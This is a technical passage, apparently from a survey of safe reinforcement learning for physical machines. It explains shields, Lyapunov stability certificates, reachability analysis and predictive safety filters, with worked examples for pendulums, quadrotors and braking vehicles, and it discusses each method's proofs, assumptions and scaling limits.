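The size of the model is the main obstacle to computing shields in advance. The tank's game has about 600 states. Two such tanks with separate valves would have about 360,000 combined states, and three would have about 216 million. If the tanks are independent, engineers can build a separate shield for each, but they can't if the tanks share a water supply. An abstraction makes the model smaller by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the heater. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a coarse abstraction can make a shield so restrictive that the agent cannot explore properly or find its best policy.

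Their alternative is to analyse only the states the agent is about to reach. A service robot travelling along a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the end, so the shield can use that time to compute the risk of each possible turn. It considers every way other robots might move in the meantime and looks $k$ steps ahead. This avoids storing a huge table of precomputed answers, but there is no guaranteed limit on how long the calculation takes, so the robot must be able to wait if the result is late. This makes the method unsuitable for systems that need a new decision at every moment.

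An abstraction that leaves out something the real system can do is more dangerous than one that is too coarse. Suppose the inflow can reach 3 litres per second, but the engineers assumed a maximum of 2. The shield permits the valve to open when the tank holds 93 litres, and three seconds later the level could reach 102. With the correct figure, the shield would not have let the valve open when the level was above 90 litres.

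This limitation is explicit in the game's construction. If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the controller wins automatically, because it only has to be correct in environments that match the model. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that observing such behaviour shows the abstraction is wrong, so a monitor could raise an alarm. An operator alerted when the tank rises from 93 to 96 litres in the first second still has time to close the valve by breaking the three-second rule. But if the level rises normally to 97 and then jumps to 100, the alarm coincides with the violation.

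## An inverted pendulum that must not fall: stability certificates

A shield works from a finite list of situations, but the angle and speed of a balancing pole vary continuously. For such machines, control engineers often prove stability with an energy-like function. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) combined this technique with a statistical model that improves with more data. The method trained a neural network to hold a simulated pendulum upright, and the pendulum never fell during training.

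### A function that only decreases

A *Lyapunov function* $V$ assigns a number to every state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step under the policy. Total energy works for a hanging pendulum with some friction, but not for an upright one, because the potential energy is highest at the target. The designer needs a function that decreases because of what the policy does, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes finding one as hard work that demands skill and experience.

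The *region of attraction* of a policy is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target. To find part of it, take a *level set*, which contains all states with $V(x)\le c$, and check whether

$$V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) < V(x)$$

at every state in it except the target. If so, and if the dynamics and the policy are continuous, every run that starts in the level set stays there and converges. It can't cross the boundary, because $V$ would have to rise, and it can't settle anywhere else, because $V$ would still be falling there. A check of single steps thus replaces the simulation of endless runs.

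### When the model has an error

The check requires the real dynamics $f$, which engineers know only roughly. Consider a system with a single state variable $x$ and a target at 0, and let $V(x)=|x|$. The model predicts that the next state will be $0.8x$, with an error of at most 0.1. In the worst case the next state is $0.8|x|+0.1$ away from the target, so a decrease is certain only if

$$0.8|x|+0.1<|x|,\quad\text{that is,}\quad |x|>0.5.$$

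From $x=2$, the next state is at most 1.7 from the target. From $x=0.3$, it could be 0.34 away, so the certificate fails there. Once the system is within 0.5 of the target, it stays within 0.5, since $0.8\times0.5+0.1=0.5$, but it isn't guaranteed to come any closer.

Better data shrinks this zone. With an error of at most $e$, a decrease is certain wherever $|x|>5e$, so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.02 shrinks the zone from $|x|\le 0.5$ to $|x|\le 0.1$. Accuracy matters most near the target, where the allowable error is smallest. At $|x|=1$, a decrease is certain with any error below 0.2.

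Berkenkamp and colleagues get their error bound from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every state and action. They write the dynamics as a known part, such as textbook equations, plus an unknown remainder $g$, which the Gaussian process estimates. A formula called the *kernel*, $k$, specifies how strongly the values of $g$ at two points are correlated, so a measurement at one point also reduces the uncertainty nearby. After one measurement at $z_1$ with noise variance $s^2$,

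$$\sigma^2(z)=k(z,z)-\frac{k(z,z_1)^2}{k(z_1,z_1)+s^2}.$$

Suppose $\sigma$ starts at 0.05 everywhere, and the error bound is two standard deviations, or 0.1. A measurement with a noise level of 0.01 lowers the bound at the measured point to 0.02. At a point whose correlation with the measured point is 0.5, the bound only falls to 0.087.

The program can't test infinitely many states, so it tests a grid and adds a margin for the gaps. If every state lies within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point, the condition at each grid point is

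$$V(\mu)+L_V\,\beta\,\sigma \;<\; V(x)-L_{\Delta V}\,\tau.$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted next state, $\beta$ is the number of standard deviations in the error bound, and $L_V$ is the steepest slope of $V$. $L_{\Delta V}$ limits how much the change in $V$ can differ between neighbouring states. If the dynamics in the example never move two states further apart, $L_{\Delta V}$ is 2. With $\tau=0.01$, the margin is 0.02, and the uncertified zone grows from 0.5 to 0.6. A grid ten times finer reduces the zone to 0.51 but takes ten times as many tests.

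No grid removes the zone entirely, because $V$ approaches zero near the target while the margin does not. The theory therefore assumes that an initial policy already works near the target, and its actions there count as certified from the start.

### Learning inside the certified region

Engineers can design the initial policy from the known part of the model. The program then repeats five steps:

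1. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the long-run cost of controlling the system, with a penalty term based on the decrease condition.
2. Find the largest level set in which every grid point passes the test. This is the certified region.
3. Find the states and actions in this region from which the next state also lies in the region, even in the worst case.
4. Choose the pair of state and action with the most uncertain outcome, steer to that state with the current policy, and try the action.
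5. Add the measurement to the Gaussian process.

An experimental action may move the system away from the target as long as the system stays in the certified region, because the current policy acts as the backup controller and can bring it back. Suppose the region in the example is $|x|\le1.5$, and a push of size $u$ shifts the next state by $u$. At $x=1$, the next state is at most $0.8+u+0.1$, so the program can safely try any push up to 0.6.

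Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the certified region stays inside the true region of attraction throughout training and no measurement takes the system out of that true region. For an idealised version of the algorithm, they also prove that exploration eventually matches that of an ideal learner that starts from the same safe set and is given the effect of each safe action on $V$ to within $\varepsilon$. The required number of measurements grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

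The proof depends on several assumptions:

- **Smoothness:** the dynamics are deterministic, and the designer knows limits on how sharply the dynamics and the policy can change from one state to the next.
- **A correct prior:** the model's error bounds contain the true dynamics for all states, actions and updates at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$.
- **A known start:** an initial policy stabilises the system in a small region around the target.
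- **A Lyapunov function:** the designer supplies one in advance.

To satisfy the assumption about the prior with a Gaussian process, the designer must also set a limit $B_g$ on the complexity of the unknown remainder $g$, as measured by the kernel. The number of standard deviations is then

$$\beta_n=B_g+4s\sqrt{\gamma_n+1+\ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $s$ is now a bound on the noise and $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ rounds of measurement can provide about $g$. If $B_g$ is too small, the error bounds may be too narrow. Data alone cannot prove that $B_g$ is large enough, because $g$ could have a sharp bend between two measurements.

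### The pendulum and the shortcuts in its code

The pendulum's motor has limited torque, so beyond a certain angle it cannot stop the fall. For example, a motor with half the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal could not hold it still at more than 30 degrees from upright. The known part of the model left out friction and used too low a mass, so the initial policy designed from it applied too little torque and was stable only in a small region.

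The learned policy was a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true region of attraction, which the experimenters could compute because they had the simulator's equations. The learned policy also controlled the pendulum much better than the initial policy.

The code departs from the theory in several ways. Most seriously, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 2 because the theoretical value made learning too slow. Under a Gaussian distribution, two standard deviations cover the true value about 95 per cent of the time at any one state, but the theorem requires the bounds to hold at all states at once. The theorem therefore does not guarantee safety in this experiment, although the pendulum never fell in practice.

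The other shortcuts matter less for safety. Finding the policy with the largest certified region is intractable, so the program uses gradient descent and then computes the resulting policy's region, which gives up the guarantee of full exploration. If the region shrinks, the program can return to the previous policy. The program also uses an approximation of the policy's expected future cost as the Lyapunov function, computing it during training instead of having it supplied in advance.

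The grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 grid points per variable, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 tests, a cart-pole with four needs 100 million, and a drone with twelve needs $10^{24}$. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using a finer grid only where necessary.

### Verifiers in place of grids

Later methods use neural networks for both the policy and the Lyapunov function. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits 2019 work by Chang and colleagues with popularising the idea. A program trains both networks on sampled states, and a *verifier* then searches for a counterexample, a state where $V$ fails to decrease. The program adds any counterexamples to the training data and repeats the process until the verifier proves that none remain.

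The proof is essential because training a network to resemble a Lyapunov function doesn't guarantee that it is one. *MSACL* (2025) uses Lyapunov conditions in reinforcement learning training but describes its certificates as empirical approximations without strict formal guarantees.

One widely used verifier is α,β-CROWN. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that it takes a box of states and encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions. It combines these bounds through the dynamics, the policy and $V$ to find the smallest decrease in $V$ that the bounds allow in the box. If this decrease is positive, the verifier certifies the whole box. Otherwise, it splits the box and tries again.

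A simplified calculation shows why splitting is necessary. Let $V(x)=x^2$, and let the next state be $0.8x$. $V$ then decreases by $x^2-0.64x^2$, which is positive everywhere except at the target. Between $x=1$ and $x=2$, the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 2.56, so a program that bounds them separately can't rule out that $V$ rises by 1.56. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, call this the dependency problem, because the program treats two appearances of the same variable as unrelated. If the program splits the interval into quarters, it can certify three of them, and halving the quarter next to 1 lets it certify the rest.

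The linear bounds in α,β-CROWN are tighter, but the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of variables. Splitting each variable's range into eight pieces gives 64 boxes for a pendulum with two state variables and 69 billion for a drone with twelve. Graphics processors can check tens of thousands of boxes at once, and a verifier can often certify large boxes without splitting them. But bounds also tend to be looser for systems with more variables, so the verifier has to split more boxes.

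Verification also does not show that the model is accurate, and many of these methods assume that the equations of motion are exact. In one benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a small network approximates the motion of a quadrotor, so a proof about that benchmark applies to the approximation and not the aircraft. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) instead builds its controller from measurements and reports a formal certificate for a magnetically levitated iron ball, a system with three state variables.

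### The largest certified systems

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), α,β-CROWN verified two versions of the pendulum in under 4 seconds each, while an older solver, dReal, took about 25 and 28 minutes. Verification time rose steeply with the number of variables, to 21 hours for a cart-pole and 58 hours for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. For the quadrotor, the proof showed only that it stays within a certain set, not that it returns to the target.

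For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, a search after training often still found counterexamples. More than a million simulated flights from random starts all converged. This bounds the failure rate at about 3 in a million for starts drawn the same way, but does not prove that every start is safe.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by using a network for $V$ made of flat pieces. Its program lists all the pieces and checks each one separately. The slope of $V$ is constant within a piece, so only the dynamics and the controller are still nonlinear. To confirm that $V$ is positive, the program needs to check only the corners of each piece.

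For a two-joint robot arm with a neural controller, $V$ had about 3,000 pieces, and finding and verifying it took 53 minutes. Of the three other methods, two timed out after an hour. The third certified only a tiny region in two runs and produced no certificate in the others. Hyperlyve verified the completed function in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN had not finished after an hour.

| System | State variables | What the proof shows | Time |
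|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Li and colleagues) | 2 | reaches a small set around the target | 4 seconds |
| Cart-pole (Li and colleagues) | 4 | reaches a small set around the target | 21 hours |
| Two-joint arm (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 4 | $V$ decreases throughout a box, except very near the target | 53 minutes, including training of $V$ |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane (Li and colleagues) | 6 | stays within a set | 58 hours |
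| Quadrotor (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | 10 | runs approach one another while inside a region | under 10 minutes, including training |
| Epidemic on a network (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 10 | $V$ decreases throughout a box, except very near the target | 77 seconds, including training of $V$ |

Neither of the ten-variable results shows that a neural controller returns a machine to its target. The epidemic model has no controller. The quadrotor proof uses a *contraction metric*, a measure of distance under which any two runs approach each other, but the guarantee applies only while both runs stay in the region, which the proof does not require. The proof's main test checks the corners of a set of matrices. The number of corners doubles with each added variable, reaching 1,024 for ten.

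An arm at the edge of the box may be moving outwards and leave it, so a Lyapunov function that decreases throughout the box guarantees convergence only from level sets that fit inside the box.

Certified regions also tend to cover a smaller share of the state space as the number of variables grows. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports tests on a network of linked systems in which the share fell from 87 per cent with two variables to 0.85 per cent with eight. Geometry may explain much of this decline, since a disc fills 79 per cent of the square around it but an eight-dimensional ball fills only 1.6 per cent of its cube.

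Certificates exist for much larger systems that can be divided into small parts. *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) reports certificates for networks with up to 2,000 state variables, though not for neural controllers. The method finds a Lyapunov function for each part and combines them, which requires the parts to have polynomial dynamics and to satisfy a condition on how strongly they affect one another.

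A faster computer or a better program may extend the range, but probably no method is efficient in every case. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that verifying a Lyapunov function made of flat pieces is co-NP-complete, and all known algorithms for co-NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

### Training a policy that is easier to verify

Another approach is to train the policy so that the verifier's bounds stay tight. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) assume that each sensor reading may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$. At each training step, they compute a set containing every action the policy could take in response to such readings. The training objective rewards good performance at the centre of this set and penalises its width.

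Suppose a policy's command is twice the angle plus the angular velocity. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.1, the command can be wrong by up to $2\times0.1+0.1=0.3$. Reducing the weight on the angle from 2 to 1 lowers this to 0.2 but weakens the response. The program represents the sets as *zonotopes*, shapes defined by a centre and a list of directions in which they extend, because these are easy to pass through a network's layers.

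Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task, a pendulum and two simplified quadrotors. In the best case, they could verify the resulting policies for input errors 9 times larger than with other training methods. Policies trained against simulated attacks resisted those attacks, but their guaranteed worst-case performance was no better than that of ordinary policies.

Set-based training also made verification faster. On the navigation task, the tool CORA verified a set-based policy in 2 seconds and an ordinary one in 423 seconds. Two other tools could verify only the set-based policy. A version that computes sets only for the policy took roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times as long to train as the ordinary method.

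CORA encloses all states that the system can reach within a fixed time, so this kind of verification does not cover later behavior and is not a stability proof. Training alone guarantees nothing, and each finished policy still needs verification with an accurate model. Wendl and colleagues note that existing tools can't handle the complex simulated robots common in reinforcement learning. The most robust policies were also more cautious, and on one quadrotor task they reached the goal later.

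### Obstacles and limits

A stable system can still hit an obstacle on its way to the target, like the drone in the corridor. The designer can prevent collisions by allowing only starts from a level set that contains no obstacle, but this may also rule out safe starts. Suppose a pendulum has the Lyapunov function $V=\theta^2+\omega^2$, where $\theta$ is its angle in radians and $\omega$ its angular velocity in radians per second, and there is a wall at $\theta=0.3$. Allowing only starts with $V<0.09$ keeps the pendulum off the wall, but it also rules out a start at $\theta=0.1$ and $\omega=0.4$, where $V=0.17$, even if the pendulum would turn back at $\theta=0.25$.

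The function $V$ determines the shape of its level sets, so they may fit badly between obstacles, and a moving obstacle would require a new calculation. Barrier functions avoid some of this difficulty because designers build them around the permitted states.

As with safety filters, the proof covers the motor's limits only if the model includes them. In the 2025 method by Li and colleagues, the final layer of the policy network keeps every command within the motor's range. Limits on other quantities, such as speed, must be handled the same way as walls.

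In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) later made such limits explicit. Their controller predicts a range of possible trajectories, checks that all of them respect the limits, and requires each plan to end in a set where safe actions remain available. These guarantees hold with high probability if the statistical model is reliable. They tested the controller on a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole.

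## A quadrotor learning in wind: reachability and predictive filters

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the largest set of states from which a machine can avoid obstacles forever, even under the worst disturbance within an assumed limit. Because it starts from the obstacles themselves, it avoids the poor fit between them and a Lyapunov function's level sets. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, used this method to protect a real quadrotor, a four-rotor helicopter, while it learned to fly close to the floor.

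### A game against the worst disturbance

The experiments concerned vertical flight only. The state $x$ consists of the altitude $h$ and the vertical speed $v$, and the quadrotor has to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. The model is

$$\dot h = v,\qquad \dot v = k_T\,u + k_0 - 9.8 + d,$$

where $u$ is the thrust command, from 0 to 1, and $k_T$ and $k_0$ are constants that the experimenters measured with the vehicle on a scale. The disturbance $d$ is an acceleration that covers everything else, such as wind. Nobody knows it exactly, but the analysis needs a lower and an upper bound for it.

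Reachability analysis sets up a game like the water tank's, in which the opponent picks $d$ within these bounds. Let $l(x)$ be the distance to the nearer of the floor and the ceiling, negative for states beyond them. The controller tries to maximise the smallest value of $l$ over the whole flight, and the opponent tries to minimise it. The *value function* $V(x)$ is that smallest value when the flight starts at $x$ and both play perfectly. If $V(x)=0.3$, the controller can stay at least 0.3 metres from the floor and the ceiling in any wind within the bounds. If $V(x)$ is negative, the opponent can force a collision. The safe set contains all states with $V(x)\ge 0$.

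A computer finds $V$ on a grid of states by working backwards from the limits. With time divided into short steps, it starts from $V_0=l$ and repeats

$$V_{j+1}(x)=\min\Big\{\,l(x),\;\max_{u}\min_{d}V_j\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

until the values stop changing. Each repetition looks one step further into the future. In continuous time, this calculation becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation.

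The solution also gives a safe action for every state, which is the action that raises $V$ fastest under the worst disturbance. The complete controller applies the learned policy wherever $V(x)>0$ and the safe action everywhere else. This is enough to keep the state in the safe set because the state changes continuously and can leave only by crossing the boundary. Inside the set, the policy can take any action, including switching off the motors.

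### When the assumed push is too small

A simpler vehicle shows how much depends on the bounds. It approaches a wall at 5 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If the wind can push it towards the wall with an acceleration of up to $w$, the brakes can slow it by only $5-w$, and the value function is

$$V(D,v)=D-\frac{v^2}{2(5-w)},$$

where $D$ is the distance to the wall. In still air, the vehicle needs 2.5 metres to stop. With a worst-case push of 1 metre per second squared it needs 3.1 metres, and with a push of 3 it needs 6.25. If the push can exceed 5, the brakes can't hold the vehicle even at rest, and the safe set is empty.

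Suppose the engineers assume a push of at most 1, but the real push is 3. The controller lets the vehicle come within 3.1 metres of the wall at full speed and then brakes as hard as it can. The vehicle slows at only 2 metres per second squared and hits the wall at about 3.5 metres per second. Assuming a push of 3 would prevent the crash but would forbid full speed anywhere within 6.25 metres of the wall, even in still air.

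Fisac and colleagues proved that the safe action can keep $V$ at or above some $\alpha$ between zero and the present value of $V$ if the bounds hold at every state with $V(x)=\alpha$. The bounds can be wrong at other states. In the example, suppose the assumed push of 1 is correct wherever $V=2$ but too small near the wall. A vehicle remains safe if it starts braking when $V$ falls to 2, which at full speed happens 5.1 metres from the wall. A program that detects a wrong bound early enough can therefore still prevent a collision.

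### Checking the bounds in flight

To detect such errors, the program subtracts the model's predicted acceleration from the measured acceleration and fits a Gaussian process to the differences. It then uses the 95 per cent interval at each grid point as the new bound on $d$ and recomputes $V$. This took about 2 seconds for the quadrotor, too long to respond to a sudden change.

Between these updates, a faster check computes the probability, given all the measurements so far, that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bounds in use. If the probability falls below a threshold, the safe action replaces the policy's action, even when the state is deep inside the safe set. For example, an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 95 per cent bounds of ±0.98. If new measurements move the estimate to 0.8 and the standard deviation stays the same, the probability drops to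 64 per cent. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the safety controller would take over.

The check guarantees only that, with at least the computed probability, the safe action keeps $V$ from falling at that moment. It does not establish safety for the whole flight. Fisac and colleagues also derived a stronger test of whether the bounds hold on an entire level set, but the numerical methods they considered could efficiently handle only about 25 sample points at a time, so the flights used the weaker check.

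### Three flight experiments

In the first experiment, a Pelican quadrotor had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 metres and at 0.1 metres. It started in mid-air with all the policy's weights at zero, so it fell. The safety controller, which assumed a disturbance of at most ±1.5 metres per second squared, commanded full thrust at the boundary of the safe set and stopped the fall just above the floor. After about 40 seconds, the policy could make the quadrotor climb towards its target, and by 60 seconds the quadrotor was roughly following the commanded path. From then on, the safety controller intervened only during fast descents. Its early interventions slowed the learning, because the algorithm learns from the effects of its own commands and the safety controller kept replacing them.

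The second experiment started with a hand-tuned policy and the same bounds, but the program updated the bounds in flight. The first 10 seconds of data produced bounds that were too narrow and a safe set that was too large. The probability check detected the mismatch several times and kept the quadrotor away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the program computed a safe set between the first two in size, and the check did not trigger again.

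In the third experiment, the researchers used a lighter Hummingbird quadrotor with fixed bounds of ±2 metres per second squared. After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the ground that blew sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect was strongest near the floor. The quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly without the probability check, but stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight when the check was used.

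This is direct evidence that a correct reachability calculation can fail on a real machine and that monitoring its assumptions can prevent the failure. However, the conditions were favourable, because a motion-capture system measured the quadrotor's state and a separate controller kept it level. The fan's effect also grew gradually towards the floor, which gave the check time to respond. The check might not have responded in time to a sudden gust just above the floor.

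### The cost of a grid

The grid for vertical flight has only two dimensions. Yun and colleagues evaluated a vehicle with three state variables on a grid of 201 × 121 × 201 points, or about 4.9 million. As with the grid test for Lyapunov functions, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. The program has to update every point at each iteration, because each point's value depends on the values at the states the vehicle could reach next.

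Obstacles make this worse. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, notes that a certificate computed in advance for new environments has to treat the environment as part of the state. If a robot might meet an obstacle anywhere on a floor, the obstacle's position adds two variables. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to methods that divide a system into loosely connected parts. Another solution is to skip computing the full safe set and check at each step only whether the machine can reach safety from its current state.

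### Planning an escape at every step

A *predictive safety filter* makes this check by planning. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed one for nonlinear machines. At each step, it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\lVert u_0-u_{\text{proposed}}\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in X,\;\; u_i\in U,\;\; x_N\in S_T,$$

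where $x_0$ is the current state, $X$ and $U$ contain the permitted states and actions, and $S_T$ is a small *terminal set* in which a known controller can keep the machine safe for ever. The filter applies only the first action of the plan and then plans again.

In still air, the braking vehicle from the earlier example plans six steps of 0.2 seconds each and must end at rest. At 4 metres from the wall, the policy proposes holding its speed of 5 metres per second. That step covers 1 metre and five steps of full braking cover another 2.5, so the filter allows it. At 3 metres, the policy proposes the same action, which would leave 2 metres, less than the 2.5 needed to stop. The filter rejects the proposal, but the five braking steps from the previous plan are still available, so the vehicle can still stop in time. The gentlest safe first action is braking at 2.5 metres per second squared.

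The general proof uses the same idea. If the filter had a plan at the last step and the model is exact, the rest of that plan is a safe plan one step shorter. When the program cannot find a new plan of full length, it looks for one of length $N-1$, then $N-2$, and so on. Either the program finds a full-length plan again, or the system reaches the terminal set, where the known controller takes over.

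If the model has errors, the machine will not be exactly where the old plan predicted, so Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits more the further ahead a plan goes. This leaves room for later corrections. In their simulated pendulum, the limits tighten by 2 per cent one step ahead and by 38 per cent at the end of a 20-step plan. The filter also avoids plans that pass through states where the model is too uncertain. The proof guarantees safety with a chosen probability, provided that a first plan exists, the model's error bounds are correct and small enough, and feedback can shrink small deviations from a planned path.

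The pendulum had to swing from hanging to upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. It succeeded after 8 training episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, without breaking a limit. Without the filter, the same learning policy broke the limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the amount of tightening by simulation, so the success does not show that the theorem's conditions held.

A disturbance larger than expected can leave the filter without a plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second planning problem that always has a solution because it penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them. Its solutions steer the machine back towards states from which the original filter works, though the machine may be outside its limits during the recovery.

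### Simulating a backup controller

Solving a nonlinear planning problem many times a second can be difficult. *Model predictive shielding* instead simulates one fixed backup controller. Before allowing the policy's action, the shield computes the state it would lead to and simulates the backup controller from there for up to $N$ steps. If the simulated machine reaches a known invariant set without leaving the safe set, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it applies the backup controller's action for one step and checks the policy again at the next. Some other filters blend the policy's and backup controller's commands instead of choosing one.

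Bastani's proof is by induction. A state is recoverable if the backup controller can bring the machine from there to the invariant set safely within $N$ steps. The machine starts in the invariant set, so its first state is recoverable. The shield allows the policy's action only after confirming that the next state is recoverable. Otherwise, it applies the backup action, which moves the machine one step along a safe path to the invariant set, so the next state is also recoverable.

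The backup controller has two parts. A simple feedback controller holds the machine near a resting state, such as a walking robot standing still, and engineers must verify its invariant set in advance. A second controller brings the machine to this set. It can be an unverified neural network, because the shield simulates it before relying on it. If the network performs poorly, the shield blocks more actions but still keeps the machine safe. The proof assumes that the simulation matches the real machine exactly.

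Bastani tested the shield on a simulated cart-pole that had to move right while keeping its pole within 0.15 radians of upright. The learned policy was trained on 200-step runs and stayed safe for that long without a shield. In 1,000-step runs, almost none of the states it visited were safe, while the shielded version stayed safe throughout. A shield with only the feedback controller was also safe but barely moved the cart. Bastani verified the invariant set using a polynomial approximation of the cart-pole's equations, and acknowledges that the formal guarantee does not hold for such approximations.

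*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends the method to random disturbances with a known distribution. It uses sampled trajectories to estimate how far the machine may stray from its backup plan, which gives a safety guarantee that holds with high probability.

### Recovery with a learned model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) removes the need for a known model. The method fits Gaussian processes to the machine's behaviour during training and uses them to predict an ellipsoid of likely states for each step of the backup manoeuvre. The shield allows an action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the backup controller's invariant set.

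Each check allows a small risk, and the risks add up over a run. If the allowed risk is 1 in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is 90 per cent. Using ellipsoids avoids having to confirm such a small risk by sampling, which would take about 46,000 simulated manoeuvres per check.

The experiments covered ten simulated tasks with five training runs each. The table gives reward and percentage probability of safety at the end of training for four of the tasks. Model predictive shielding ran on an easier version of each task, with exact equations and no noise. CPO had no model or backup controller.

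| Task | Gaussian process shield | Model predictive shielding | CPO | Guaranteed safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 91.3 / 100 | 85.1 / 100 | −30.4 / 99.5 | 90 |
| Obstacle course 2 | 22.9 / 100 | −1.8 / 100 | 15.3 / 93.9 | 98 |
| Moving cart-pole | 30.7 / 100 | 43.2 / 100 | 152.0 / 98.0 | 98 |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 / 100 | 1,000 / 100 | 1,005 / 97.6 | 90 |

The new shield reached 100 per cent measured safety on all ten tasks, but only after enough data had been collected for the model. Violations occurred early in training, when a real machine would most need protection. On the hopping robot, which has 11 observed variables, the verified invariant set was so small that the shield intervened at every step. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright, but the policy never controlled it.

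The proof makes strong assumptions. Engineers must already have a linear backup controller and a set that remains invariant under every disturbance and sensor error, which is hard to meet when the machine's dynamics are unknown. The machine must start in this set, its dynamics must be smooth, the Gaussian processes must have correct error bounds, and the predicted states must follow a nearly Gaussian distribution.

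The ellipsoids are also smaller than the proof requires, because their size comes from the formula for a single variable. With four variables and a tolerance of 0.01 per cent, a Gaussian state falls outside such an ellipsoid about 0.8 per cent of the time. Making the ellipsoids about 30 per cent wider would correct this but cause more interventions.

### Learning a better backup controller

Yun and colleagues (2026) address small recoverable regions by training the backup controller first. It receives a reward of $\beta^{n}$ if it safely reaches a small certified set after $n$ steps, and nothing if it fails. With $\beta=0.99$, the reward is 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.61 after 50, so training favours fast recoveries. They then train the task policy with a filter as its last layer. The filter simulates the backup manoeuvre and replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that keeps the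 manoeuvre safe. Gradients can be computed through this layer during training, so the policy learns to work with the filter.

PS2-RL was tested on two simulated tasks whose target paths are designed to leave the safe set. In one, a wheeled vehicle has to stay within 1.8 metres of a lane's centre while its target path swings out to 2.5 metres. In the other, a quadrotor with ten state variables flies a vertical loop under a ceiling that the target path crosses. Each method was trained 10 times, with 1,000 test episodes per run. The table gives the typical position error in metres and the percentage of episodes without a violation.

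| Method | Lane keeping | Quadrotor loop |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 / 100 | 0.59 / 100 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 / 100 | 1.34 / 100 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 / 97.8 | 1.99 / 100 |
| Barrier filter | 1.75 / 100 | 3.71 / 100 |
| CPO | 2.51 / 64.2 | 10.62 / 70.0 |

After training, the backup controller could recover from 84 per cent of the relevant quadrotor states, up from 60 per cent, which explains much of the gain over the hand-designed version. Adding the filter only after training left the quadrotor just as safe but made its tracking 41 to 45 per cent worse. Without the filter, no episode was safe. With model predictive shielding, some episodes went outside the lane by up to 0.67 metres. The method's proof rules this out, so at least one of the proof's assumptions must have failed in that test.

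The finished quadrotor controller needs 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor. Doubling the number of state variables multiplies the computation needed to simulate the manoeuvre and its sensitivities by about eight. On a grid with 200 points per variable, going from five variables to ten multiplies the number of points by 320 billion.

The guarantee requires a certified set around a resting state and a starting state from which the backup controller can recover. The constraints must also hold throughout the manoeuvre, although the program checks them only at a finite number of moments. The guarantee also requires exact, deterministic dynamics, so it would not cover an unexpected disturbance like the fan that Fisac and colleagues switched on.

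## Barrier filters with a learned model: simulated quadrotors

Reachability filters store a value for every point on a grid, and predictive filters plan or simulate an escape at every step. A *control barrier function* reduces the safety check to an inequality about the next step alone, but it still requires a model to predict that step. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, fitted such models to data for simulated quadrotors and other machines. They found that a margin meant to cover 95 per cent of the model's errors covered as few as 3 per cent once a trained policy was flying.

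### One inequality per step

A control barrier function $h$ is non-negative on the safe set, and its value limits how fast the machine may approach the edge. In discrete time the condition is

$$h(x_{k+1})\;\ge\;(1-\eta)\,h(x_k),$$

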